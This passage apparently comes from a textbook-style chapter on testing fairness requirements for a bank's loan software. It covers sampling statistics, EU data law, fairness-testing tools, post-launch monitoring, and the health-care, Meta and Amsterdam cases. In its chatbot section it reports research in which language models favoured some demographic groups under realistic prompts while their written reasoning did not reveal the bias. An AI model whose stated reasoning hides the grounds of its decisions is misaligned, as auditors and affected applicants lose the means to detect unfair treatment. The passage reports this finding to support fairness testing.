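The hypothetical lending system used earlier to illustrate the choice of measure approves 62% of 1,000 applicants in one group and 76% of 1,000 in the other. The ratio of these rates is 0.82, slightly above a limit of 0.80, such as the one in the American four-fifths rule. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 0.77 to 0.87, so the system may or may not meet the limit. If the approval rates stayed the same, the bank would need about 9,300 applicants in each group for the whole interval to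 lie above 0.80.

Now suppose the bank sets a limit of five percentage points on the gap in approvals among people who would repay. The software approves 90% of 400 such people in one group and 87% of 200 in the other. In percentage points, the gap and its margin of error are

$$3 \pm 1.96 \times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{400} + \frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{200}} \approx 3 \pm 5.5$$

so the interval runs from about −2.5 to 8.5. The verdict depends on the pass rule:

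| Pass rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The measured gap is at most five points | Pass |
| The gap is not statistically significant, meaning that the interval includes zero | Pass |
| The whole interval is within five points | Not shown |

The significance rule is the worst of these because a bank can pass it more easily by collecting less data. Software that approved 18 of 20 good borrowers in one group and 14 of 20 in the other would pass, despite a gap of 20 percentage points.

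The last rule is the stricter alternative to F1's own. With a measured gap of three points, it requires about 1,950 people who would repay in each group. If the *true* gap is three points, a sample of that size may still fail, because about half of all samples would show a larger gap. For an 80% chance of passing, the bank would need about 4,000 such people per group.

F1 also compares every pair of the five ethnic groups, which makes ten comparisons. If each comparison had an 80% chance of passing and the results were independent, the software would pass all ten only 11% of the time. The comparisons overlap, so the real chance would be higher, but the bank should still plan its sample for all ten together.

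### Repayment that the bank never observes

These calculations assume that the tester knows who would repay. F1 assumes that the good borrowers among refused applicants resembled those the bank approved. An invented case shows what can happen when they did not.

In each of two groups, 1,000 loan applicants would have repaid. Loan officers approved 900 of them in group a, but only the strongest 500 in group b. In both groups, the new software would approve 95% of the repaying applicants the officers approved and 60% of those they refused.

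| Good borrowers whom the software approves | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Among those the officers approved | 855 of 900 (95%) | 475 of 500 (95%) |
| Among those the officers refused | 60 of 100 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Among all good borrowers | 915 of 1,000 (91.5%) | 775 of 1,000 (77.5%) |

The tester can calculate only the first row and finds no gap, although the true gap is 14 points. A larger sample of past loans would not help, because it would leave out the same people.

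Lending to a random sample of refused applicants would help, but the sample has to be fairly large. If the bank had lent to one in 20, it would have found about 25 good borrowers among the 500 refused in group b. The estimate for the whole group would then have a margin of error of about ten points. Lending to one in five would halve the margin, but more borrowers would default.

Credit records are a cheaper source of evidence about whether refused applicants would have repaid, since some of them borrow elsewhere. But the records leave out people every lender refused, and someone who defaulted on an expensive loan might have repaid a cheaper one.

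### Ethnicity data that the bank may not hold

The test also requires data on each applicant's ethnic group, so the conflict between the EU's data-protection law (GDPR) and the AI Act's bias checks applies here. The conflict affects some protected characteristics more than others because, as Ramadan and colleagues point out, "protected characteristics" is a broader category than the sensitive data covered by Article 9 of the GDPR. Article 9 restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health, but not sex or age, so a bank can usually compare women and men more easily than ethnic groups.

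Amendments to the EU AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and widened the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The Act's duties on credit software therefore do not yet apply.

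A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The EU's data-protection authorities had asked for that strict test in January, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the main safeguards:

- synthetic or anonymized data would not achieve the purpose;
- technical limits restrict the re-use of the data;
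- security is state-of-the-art;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias.

The law firm DLA Piper describes the safeguards as cumulative, so a provider has to meet all of them. The article also covers some other providers and some deployers, the organisations that use a system they didn't build, so a bank that buys its loan software should ask a lawyer which conditions apply. The deletion rule may make F1's yearly test harder, because the bank might have to collect the data again each time.

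The data may be incomplete even when the tester has permission to use it. F1 relies on a voluntary form, and people who leave it blank may differ from those who fill it in. Suppose two-thirds of a group's good borrowers state their ethnicity, and the software approves 90% of them but only 81% of the others. The tester will record an approval rate of 90%, but the true rate is 87%.

### Themis and tests that change one input

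Some tests need neither repayment records nor anyone's real ethnicity. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, introduced Themis, an early program that tests other software for discrimination:

1. The tester supplies a list of the software's inputs and their permitted values.
2. Themis generates applications at random.
3. It runs the software on each application, changes only the protected characteristic, and runs it again.
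4. It reports the share of applications for which the decision changed, called the causal discrimination score.

Nobody has to know the right decision for any application, because the test only checks whether the two decisions match.

Themis can also calculate a group score, the difference between groups' approval rates. Galhotra and colleagues use an invented loan program to show why this may not be enough. The program approves a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The group score is zero, although the program selects applicants from the two groups in completely different ways.

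The evaluation of Themis covered 20 versions of eight systems, trained on American census records or German credit data. Twelve used methods meant to prevent discrimination. One of these, a decision tree designed not to discriminate by sex, had a group score of 0.52% for sex but a causal score of 11.27%. Its causal score for race was 38.40%, so avoiding one kind of discrimination had not prevented another. Changing some combination of sex, marital status and race altered the decision for 77.2% of applications.

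Testing every combination of characteristics takes many runs, since the 13 characteristics in the census data form 8,191 combinations. Themis can skip some of them because adding a characteristic to a combination never lowers its score. If the score for race alone exceeds the tester's threshold, Themis doesn't need to test race together with sex.

Themis generates applications that no real person would submit, so a score of 11% does not mean that 11% of a bank's customers are affected. Galhotra and colleagues suggest using realistic applications instead, but they did not evaluate this option. They also prove that a group score cannot exceed the matching causal score, yet one system in their results had a group score of 8.90% and a causal score of 7.20%. Sampling error probably explains this, and it would matter to a bank with a two-point limit.

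For F1, this kind of test can confirm that changing an applicant's ethnicity has no effect, but it cannot check the limit on approval rates or detect the use of a proxy such as postcode.

Later tools use better search methods. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes Aequitas, a test generator unrelated to the audit program of the same name. The generator samples applications at random until it finds some that reveal discrimination, then looks for more among similar applications. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* extends the search beyond pairs to applicants whose results split into many distinct clusters when only their protected characteristics change.

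### FairSquare and mathematical proof

A test can find a pair of applicants whom the software treats differently, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Verification tools such as *Fairify* (2022), which works on neural networks, try to prove that no such pair exists. *Fairify* looks for two inputs that differ only in protected attributes but lead to different predictions. If it can rule out such a pair, the result covers every permitted input. The tool does not need training data.

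Group measures are harder to verify because they depend on how many people of each kind apply. FairSquare, a 2017 tool by Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, analyses a program's code together with a statistical model of the population. It does this before anyone uses the program, although Ramadan and colleagues class it as a run-time method.

Suppose a program approves everyone who earns at least €30,000, and in the population model 80% of group a and 60% of group b earn that much. The ratio of approval rates is exactly 0.75, with no sampling error, so the program fails a required minimum of 0.80. If 66% of group b earned that much in the model, the ratio would be 0.825 and the same program would pass. The proof is therefore only as reliable as the population model. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016), which presents a forerunner of FairSquare, describes a possible future in which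 regulation requires organisations to check their programs against a current population model.

Exact proofs also become slow for large models. A tool can show that a system is not robust by finding one bad input, but to compare groups it has to count how many people get each decision. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) therefore estimates the ratio from samples and guarantees that the chance of a wrong answer stays below a small limit, which the tester can choose in advance.

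### MBFair and checks on designs

Developers can look for some faults before they write any code. MBFair checks software designs for violations of individual fairness. The designs are in UML, a standard notation for software diagrams. *Data Protection Assurance by Design* (Ramadan, 2020) presents an earlier version of the method, using a school as an example.

The school gives scholarships to students who have an outstanding education and belong to at least one club. The only club is the basketball team, which accepts students who are at least 170 cm tall and of normal weight. The scholarship rule does not mention height, but experts have listed height as a proxy for gender.

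The analyst first marks the protected characteristics, the sensitive decisions and any attributes whose use is justified. The method then calls for claims in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time. Two of the four claims about height are

$$\text{height} \geq 170 \rightarrow \Diamond\,(\text{scholarship} = \text{true})$$

$$\neg(\text{height} \geq 170) \rightarrow \Diamond\,(\text{scholarship} = \text{true})$$

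where $\Diamond$ means "eventually". The other two replace "true" with "false". A program called a model checker explores the possible runs of the design and reports which claims hold. Ramadan interprets the results as showing which decisions are possible:

| Student's height | Can the school award the scholarship? | Can it refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 170 cm | Yes | Yes |
| Under 170 cm | No | Yes |

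A shorter student can never get a scholarship, however good their grades. When a claim fails, the model checker also produces a trace of the steps behind the failure, which the analyst can follow back to the basketball team.

The rule for interpreting the results can wrongly report a violation. In the 2020 version, a design passes only if one decision is possible at every height and the other is impossible at every height. Suppose the school used height only to choose team shirts. Students of any height could then win or lose a scholarship, depending on their education, so the design would fail even though height didn't affect the decision. Checking only whether both heights have the same possible decisions would avoid this mistake, but it would pass a design that required better grades from shorter students. A precise check has to compare students who differ only in height.

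Ramadan also lists limits of the method. It handles fixed if-then rules but not machine learning, and it misses proxies formed by combining several attributes. It can also raise a false alarm when a later step in the design cancels an earlier difference.

In the thesis's loan example, the design sends an application to risk analysis only if the applicant has a clean credit history and more than €1,000 in savings. The check found four violations, because credit history and savings each acted as a proxy for both age and citizenship. If the analyst had marked both attributes as justified, the method would have generated no claims about them and found no violations. F1 permits repayment history but does not mention savings, so the bank would have to decide whether using savings is justified before running the check.

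*MBFair* (Ramadan, Konersmann and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with manual analysis and reports a 46% chance that analysts working without the method would overlook real discrimination. This is a good reason to automate the search, even if people still have to review the results.

### The plan for FairCheck

FairCheck is the planned companion to the drafting tool FairReq. Ramadan and colleagues want it to carry written fairness requirements into the design and code, then check them automatically whenever developers change the software. It would treat a machine-learning component as a black box and examine the data that flows around it.

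In one example, a bank sends applicants with incomes above 5,000 to one model and everyone else to another. If income is a proxy for age, the two models may treat older and younger people differently, and FairCheck would flag the risk before the bank had trained either model. It would also generate test cases to check that protected attributes and their proxies do not influence the decision.

The researchers plan to test with synthetic data to avoid using real people's sensitive data. Tests with synthetic applicants can show whether the software reacts to ethnicity, but not how often it refuses real applicants, unless someone already knows the relevant patterns. FairCheck could therefore help enforce F1's ban on using ethnicity or postcode, but the two-point limit would still need a test on results. The 2025 plan does not yet include an evaluation.

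### Fair parts that make an unfair system

A bank's decision often passes through several components, and each can pass its own test while the whole system fails. Suppose an identity check clears 90% of good borrowers in both groups, and a credit model approves 80% of good borrowers in both groups. In group a, everyone who fails the identity check would also fail the credit check, so the bank lends to 80% of good borrowers. In group b, no one fails both checks, so the bank lends to only 70%, a gap of ten points between the groups.

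Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, prove a similar result for components that compete. Suppose the bank's website has room for one advertisement, and savings accounts take priority over loans. If $p$ is the chance that the savings department wants to show its advertisement to a visitor, and $p'$ is the chance for the loan department, the visitor sees the loan advertisement with probability

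$$(1-p)\,p'$$

The loan department treats women and men alike, with $p' = 0.8$ for both. The savings department has a legitimate reason to prefer women, with $p = 0.6$ for women and $0.2$ for men. Women then see the loan advertisement 32% of the time and men 64%. Dwork and Ilvento show that changing the tie-breaking rule does not remove the problem in general, because under any such rule some individually fair components become unfair when they compete.

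Their remedy is to pick a department at random first and let only that one decide. If each department is equally likely to be picked, women and men would both see the loan advertisement 40% of the time. The drawback is that the advertising space sometimes stays empty.

Decisions about different people can also depend on one another. If the bank stops lending when its monthly budget runs out, people who hear about the loans late may miss out even though the software judges every application fairly. If the full list of applicants is known, one solution is to consider them in random order.

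Dwork and Ilvento also show that components that look unfair on their own can make up a fair system. A bank should therefore test components to locate faults, but judge the system by its final decisions. For F1, that means testing the decisions of the software and the loan officers together.

### Monitoring after launch

*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) points out that fairness often can't be proved before launch for realistic systems, which may contain learned components and accept a huge range of inputs. The paper proposes checking fairness continuously while the system runs.

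*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's later tool, which lets users write a fairness measure almost as they would in mathematics. It updates the rates as new decisions arrive, plots them, and raises an alarm when the gap exceeds the limit. A check on the COMPAS data that used to take 30 lines now takes 13.

Even short rules need checking. The paper's one-line rule for equalized odds, for example, compares only people whose actual outcome was negative. That covers half of the measure, so a tester who copied the rule would need a second one for people whose outcome was positive.

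Baumeister and colleagues also used FairMon on the Google Play Store's moderation decisions for December 2025, which the company has to report to an EU database. Software made more than 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends, a pattern that a monthly average would have hidden. A regulator might want to ask why the German share differed, though the figures do not show whether the German decisions were better or worse.

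Frequent checks can cause false alarms. If a bank tests for a statistically significant gap on each of 250 working days, at the usual 5% level, a fair system will set off about 12 alarms a year. FairMon can steady its early estimates by combining them with a prior expectation, but its printed rules compare the estimates with the limit without accounting for the margin of error. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) presents a monitor that has statistical error bounds and doesn't need access to the system's internal workings.

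Repayment takes longer to check, because F1 allows 24 months to see whether someone repays. In the meantime, the bank can monitor measures it can observe immediately, such as overall approval rates and how often loan officers overrule the software for each group. If officers start overruling more recommendations for one group, a manager can step in two years before the F1 test would reveal the effect.

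Some researchers also let software correct a gap by changing decisions as it runs, which *Algorithmic Fairness* calls enforcement. This would be difficult under F1, because the software would need to use people's ethnicity to raise one group's approval rate directly, and F1 forbids that.

### Language models and open-ended answers

Suppose the bank also offers a chatbot that answers questions about loans. It doesn't approve or refuse anyone, so there is no approval rate to compare. One customer might get an encouraging answer and another a warning about debt, and both answers could be accurate.

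The tester can still change one detail and compare the results, as Themis does, but first has to turn each answer into something countable, such as whether the chatbot suggests applying, which products it mentions, or whether it asks about debts. Each measure captures only part of what fair treatment might mean. The chatbot can also answer the same question differently each time, so the tester has to repeat the question under every name to separate the effect of the name from chance.

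The easiest way to get a rate is to give the model a yes-or-no decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job candidates, and varied the race and gender that the applications suggested. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate removed the differences in interview rates between groups. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men.

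The models could infer a candidate's group from clues such as the college they attended, so removing names would not have been enough. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks also tested open-weight models, which researchers can download and edit. When they altered these models' internal representations of race and gender, the differences between groups fell below 2.5% in every case.

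Newer models have since replaced those in the study, so a bank should not assume that its chatbot has the same bias. The study's more lasting finding is that a tester who used only the simple prompts would have passed models that failed under realistic conditions. The bank should therefore test the chatbot with the instructions and documents it will have in deployment, and repeat the test whenever any of these change.

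When answers are fully open-ended, a person or a model has to judge the text. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), OpenAI researchers gave ChatGPT the same requests under different users' names and used a second language model to look for harmful stereotypes in the differences between the answers. The second model found them in fewer than 1% of the differences. It agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time about gender, but less often about race. A bank that used such a model would have to compare its judgments with those of people from the groups concerned, since an unreliable model could miss answers that those people would find unfair.

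Test data is easier to collect for the chatbot than for the loan software. If the chatbot suggests applying in about 80% of its answers, and the limit on the gap between groups is two percentage points, the tester needs about 3,100 independent answers per group to pass it, even if the test finds no gap. A lender may wait years for that many good borrowers from a small ethnic group, but the chatbot can produce the answers in an afternoon. The answers should come from many different questions, because 3,100 answers to one question would show only how the chatbot handles that question.

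## Checking that the requirement still serves the goal

Suppose the loan software passes F1 on plenty of data, with the whole confidence interval within the limit for every pair of groups. The bank then knows that the software meets the written requirement, but not whether applicants are getting what the negotiating group asked for. Repeating the test can't show this because it only checks the software against F1. A better method is to look for a counterexample, a system that would pass the test but that the people who set the goal would still call unfair.

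### A lender that approves people at random

Suppose a lender is required to approve applicants from two groups at the same rate. Each group has 1,000 applicants, and 800 in group 1 and 600 in group 2 would repay. The lender can recognise good borrowers in group 1 and approves the 600 safest. In group 2, it approves 600 people at random.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 600 |
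| Approved and would repay | 600 | 360 |
| Expected defaults | 0 | 240 |
| Would repay, refused | 200 | 240 |

Both approval rates are 60%, so the lender passes. But 240 people in group 2 will probably end up with debts they cannot repay, while another 240 who would have repaid are refused loans. This can happen without the lender intending it, because a model trained mostly on people from group 1 may predict repayment in group 2 little better than guesswork would.

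This lender would fail F1, because it approves 75% of good borrowers in group 1 and only 60% in group 2. But a lender can also pass F1 without meeting the fairness goal. Suppose another lender approves 600 of the 800 good borrowers in group 1 and none of the bad ones. In group 2, it approves 450 of the 600 good borrowers and all 400 bad ones. It passes F1 because it approves 75% of good borrowers in each group, yet it can expect no defaults in group 1 and 400 in group 2. This lender would fail equalized odds, but a lender could satisfy equalized odds and still charge group 2 twice as much interest.

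No finite checklist covers every difference between groups, so the search for counterexamples could go on indefinitely. The bank can stop when applicants and managers consider the remaining counterexamples acceptable or too unlikely to matter, and it should record the ones they accepted. To find counterexamples, the team can ask what could change while the requirement is still met, such as which members of a group get the loans or what the loans cost. This needs no data, and the team can do it before anyone builds the software. However, someone has to think of the right counterexample, and in three real cases people noticed the problem only after a system was running.

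### Health care: cost as a stand-in for need

The developers of the American health-care software described earlier used the cost of care as a measure of patients' needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the software's risk scores with signs of uncontrolled illness and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

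Finding the fault required data on people's health and someone who doubted that cost was a good measure of need. A larger sample of cost records would not have revealed it.

Researchers raised the objection, not patients, who presumably never saw their scores. The software's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data and found the same bias. It worked with the researchers to try predicting a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone, which reduced the bias by 84%.

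F1 has a similar weak point because its definition of a good borrower depends on late payments. If the bank's staff granted payment holidays more readily to one group, the other group would have more late payments on record even if its members were equally able to pay.

### Meta: equal shares of impressions

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, over housing advertisements. The complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms partly used characteristics such as race and sex to choose which users would see an ad, according to *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*. Meta denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022), but it settled the case, paid the maximum penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a system to reduce disparities in who saw the ads.

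The goal was to stop the algorithms from steering housing ads away from people because of their race or sex. The two sides refined it into a quantity called variance, which they calculate for each ad:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|$$

An impression is one showing of an ad to a user. Here $d_g$ is group $g$'s share of the ad's impressions. Meta calculates $e_g$ as the group's share of all impressions, for any ad, that users eligible to see this ad received in the past 30 days. If women and men each received half of those 30-day impressions but women received 60% of the housing ad's impressions, the variance is 10%.

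A letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) specifies what share of housing ads must have a variance of at most 10%, and what share at most 5%. The targets rose in three stages until the end of 2023. These are the final targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, with Meta's results for two four-month periods:

| Characteristic and largest variance | Target share of ads | Late 2023 | Mid-2024 |
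|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the targets for a wider set of ads that included smaller ones. The outside reviewer was Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted. For the March 2024 edition of its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*, Guidehouse tested Meta's calculations on synthetic data and recomputed the results from totals that Meta supplied. It found that about a quarter of the audience samples it had figures for were smaller than Meta intended, but calculated that this could not have changed the verdict. Its October 2024 report again confirmed every result. The verification was careful, but Guidehouse's job was to check whether Meta met the targets, not whether they were the right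 ones.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, examined the targets themselves. They describe three ways to meet them without giving more people access to housing ads:

- **Repeat the ad.** A platform could show it once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the two sexes had equal shares of the earlier impressions, the variance would be zero.
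- **Leave out the largest campaigns.** The 10% target for race lets 19% of ads exceed the limit. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. Housing ads may follow a different pattern.
- **Level down.** A platform could show the ad to fewer people in the favoured group and to no more in the other.

The first two are hypothetical, and the researchers don't accuse Meta of either. They looked for levelling down in an experiment with 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as golf and hair care. They declared one ad in each pair to be a housing ad, which made Meta's system adjust that ad's delivery. In all 18 pairs that measured variance by race, the variance was above 10% without the adjustment and below 10% with it.

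But across all 36 pairs, the adjusted ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, the adjusted ad reached fewer people in both of the groups compared.

The variance result is weaker than it looks. Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the adjusted ads, which made those ads likely to look close to the baseline. The reach and cost figures do not depend on this estimate.

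The loss of reach was also avoidable. The researchers split the same budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and ran a separate ad for each group. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. They recommend measuring the number of people reached instead of impressions, and suggest requiring that the adjustment not reduce an ad's total impressions.

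The settlement's targets do not apply to ads for credit, such as a bank's loan ads, or to ads for jobs, but Meta voluntarily extended its system to both. When the researchers declared the hair-product ad to be a credit or job ad, Black users made up 55–60% of its audience. That was closer to the 60–65% for the unadjusted ad than to the 43–44% for the same ad declared as housing.

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. If it ended on schedule, no court has supervised the targets since.

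### Amsterdam: equal shares of wrongly flagged people

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It had good reason to be careful. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes an earlier Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, in which an algorithm played a leading role and tens of thousands of families were falsely accused of fraud.

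As its fairness measure, the city chose the number of people the model wrongly flagged, divided by everyone in the group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
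| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model failed the city's measure, but even a model that passed could have been open to objection. The figures imply that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. A model that wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group would pass, but it would flag about 35% of the non-Dutch applicants who had nothing to investigate, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

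After the city reweighted the cases in the training data, the gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and this difference grew too.

In mid-2023 the city tried the model on live applications, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but the share that found a problem hardly changed. The city shelved the project that November.

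*Researchworthiness*, the Dutch Algorithm Register's official entry for Smart Check, lists the model as out of use but still presents more equal treatment as one of its advantages, apparently based on the analysis before the pilot.

The trouble arose partly because the training data did not resemble the live applications. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the threshold for flagging too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not why the bias reversed. During the pilot, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city also lost its point of comparison.

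Some people objected to more than the error rates. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) reports that Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who informally advised the city, was shocked to hear that it planned to score every application. Choosing another fairness measure would not answer that objection.

Safeguards may not overcome people's opposition to AI either. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic opposition to it. The bank's manager also promised a right of appeal, and should ask refused applicants whether they think it makes the process fairer.

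### Where the fault lay

| Case | Main fault | What revealed it | Could the agreed test have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | Measure: cost stood for need | Data on patients' health | No, if it compared only costs |
| Meta | Measure, and a limit that exempts some ads whatever their size | Analysis of the targets, and test ads that tracked reach and cost | No, Meta passed it |
| Smart Check | Data: training cases unlike live applications | A pilot | Yes, but only on live applications |

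Testing worked best in Amsterdam, where the city chose a measure in advance and applied it to real applications before making the system permanent. In the other two cases, the test that revealed the problem used a quantity that the original requirement did not mention. Collecting the evidence was fairly straightforward once someone had proposed comparing illness with scores, or counting people instead of impressions. So testing can confirm a problem with a requirement, but only after someone suspects there is one.

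A team can also repair a requirement more easily when people agree about the goal. Hardly anyone would dispute that extra care should go to the sickest patients, so the manufacturer could change what the model predicted without reopening the debate about the goal. For Smart Check, better data might have fixed the error rates without satisfying those who thought the city should not score applicants at all. When people disagree about the goal, as they did over COMPAS, a counterexample that one side finds decisive may not persuade the other.

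### Effects over time

A rule can also give a group more loans at first and leave it worse off later. Suppose, with invented figures, that repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 20 points and defaulting lowers it by 60. For a borrower whose chance of repaying is $p$, the expected change is

$$20p - 60(1-p) = 80p - 60$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 75%. The lender that approved people at random in group 2 lent to borrowers with an average chance of 60%, so their scores fall by 12 points on average. The borrowers in group 1 all repay and gain 20 points. Since 60% of each group borrowed, the average for the whole of group 2 falls by 7.2 points and the average for group 1 rises by 12. The gap between the groups therefore grows by about 19 points in a single round of lending.

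In the next round, fewer people in group 2 will look creditworthy. To keep approval rates equal, the lender has to accept even riskier applicants, whose defaults lower the group's scores again. If other lenders use the same scores, people in group 2 will also find it harder to borrow elsewhere.

Equal approval rates do not always have this effect. If the bank instead lent to people in group 2 with an 80% chance of repaying, their scores would rise by four points on average. The bank might still lose money on them, because one default can cost it the profit from several good loans. The rule would then help group 2 at the bank's expense, and the bank would have to decide how long to accept the losses.

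F1 could miss this kind of harm because it compares only applicants who would repay. Suppose damaged credit records discourage 100 of group 2's 600 good borrowers from applying. If the software approves 90% of the good borrowers who apply in each group, it passes F1 both before and after this drop in applications, but it approves 450 good borrowers in group 2 instead of 540. The bank should track the number of applications, loans and defaults in each group every year, as well as the gap in approval rates.

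### When to reopen a requirement

The bank should decide before launch what would make it reconsider F1. Good reasons include the following:

- Applicants or managers reject a counterexample, whether imagined or real.
- An assumption behind the requirement turns out to be false, such as the one F1 makes about refused applicants.
- The bank starts using the software for different people or products, such as mortgages.
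- The law changes.
- Something F1 doesn't measure, such as the default rate or the cost of loans, gets worse for one group while the software keeps passing.

The bank should also set a date for a review, since a slow change may never trigger any of these. It does not have to start over each time. If the test data no longer resemble the applicants, the team can replace the data and keep the measure. If applicants reject a counterexample, the team may need a new measure or an additional requirement. An objection to using the software at all should go to the stakeholders who set the goal.

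A failed test is not on the list, because a bank that could rewrite the requirement after every failure would never have to change its lending. When the software fails F1, the bank should suspend and repair it. If the manager believes the failure shows a fault in F1, the bank should still publish the result under the original wording, then take the proposed change to a mixed group like the one that negotiated the goal. If the group agrees, the bank should run the old and new tests side by side for at least a year, so that applicants can see how much of any improvement comes from the new wording.

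## What development teams do with fairness requirements

The bank in these examples writes down its requirement, tests the software against it and sets a review date. Few real teams seem to do all three, judging by what practitioners tell researchers. The most detailed evidence comes from *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and de Souza Santos, December 2025).

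### Interviews with 26 practitioners

The researchers interviewed 26 people with AI projects in 23 countries, for 45 minutes on average. Most were engineers, data scientists or researchers, and their experience ranged from six months to 18 years. The invitations did not mention fairness, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it.

When asked what fairness meant, 12 participants talked mainly about data, which they thought should be balanced and accurate. Ten talked about the model, saying for example that sensitive attributes should not influence its decisions. Four described an ethical responsibility throughout the project. These views overlap, but they lead to different work. A developer with the first view might balance the training data and consider the job done without comparing the finished system's decisions across groups.

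Some participants confused fairness with accuracy. One said of a Covid-19 dataset that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". Suppose a model is right about 90% of the 800 people in one group and 45% of the 200 in another. Its overall accuracy is 81%, so this rule would count it as fair, although it is wrong about most of the smaller group. Boufaied and colleagues included this participant among the 12 who defined fairness through data, so not all 12 had a definition that a team could use.

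When participants were unfamiliar with fairness, the interviewers defined it, roughly as not discriminating on attributes such as race, religion or gender, and gave the example of a system that favours wealthy people. The participant who had equated fairness with accuracy then gave fuller answers. The explanation kept the interviews going, but some of the later answers show what people can say about fairness after hearing it explained, which may be more than they think about it at work.

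| Topic | What participants reported |
|---|---|
| Turning concerns into requirements | 10 start from problems in the data, 3 quantify or document the concern, 2 rely on stakeholders or experts |
| Documentation | 11 use shared platforms, 10 have no official record, 4 use documents such as ethics approvals, 3 keep logs |
| Validation | 3 use fairness measures, 11 use ordinary performance measures, 12 do little or no evaluation |
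| Fairness against performance, usability or deadlines | 16 leave fairness out of the decision, 6 negotiate, 4 put fairness first |

Some people gave several answers to a question and others gave none that the researchers could use.

Ten participants said they collected fairness requirements by consulting stakeholders or experts. They mostly mentioned supervisors, clients and colleagues. None of the quoted answers clearly refers to the people a system affects, so the methods for asking applicants what they consider fair seem to have had little influence here.

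The 11 who use shared platforms may not all have a written fairness requirement either. One of them described a page listing the documentation for the company's AI products, so the company has a place to record a requirement but may not have written one. One of the 10 without official records said that everything happened through internal meetings, which would leave a tester who missed the meeting with nothing to test against.

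The paper gives two sets of figures for validation. One is in the table above. In the other, two people used fairness measures, 16 used performance measures and eight did little or nothing. In both sets, at most three of the 26 people measured fairness directly.

#### When a deadline approaches

Sixteen participants left fairness out when it competed with performance, usability or a deadline, and sixteen put product features ahead of it. One said "we didn't have a requirement for fairness, so there wasn't a trade off". A data science manager said that "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement, it would be deprioritized".

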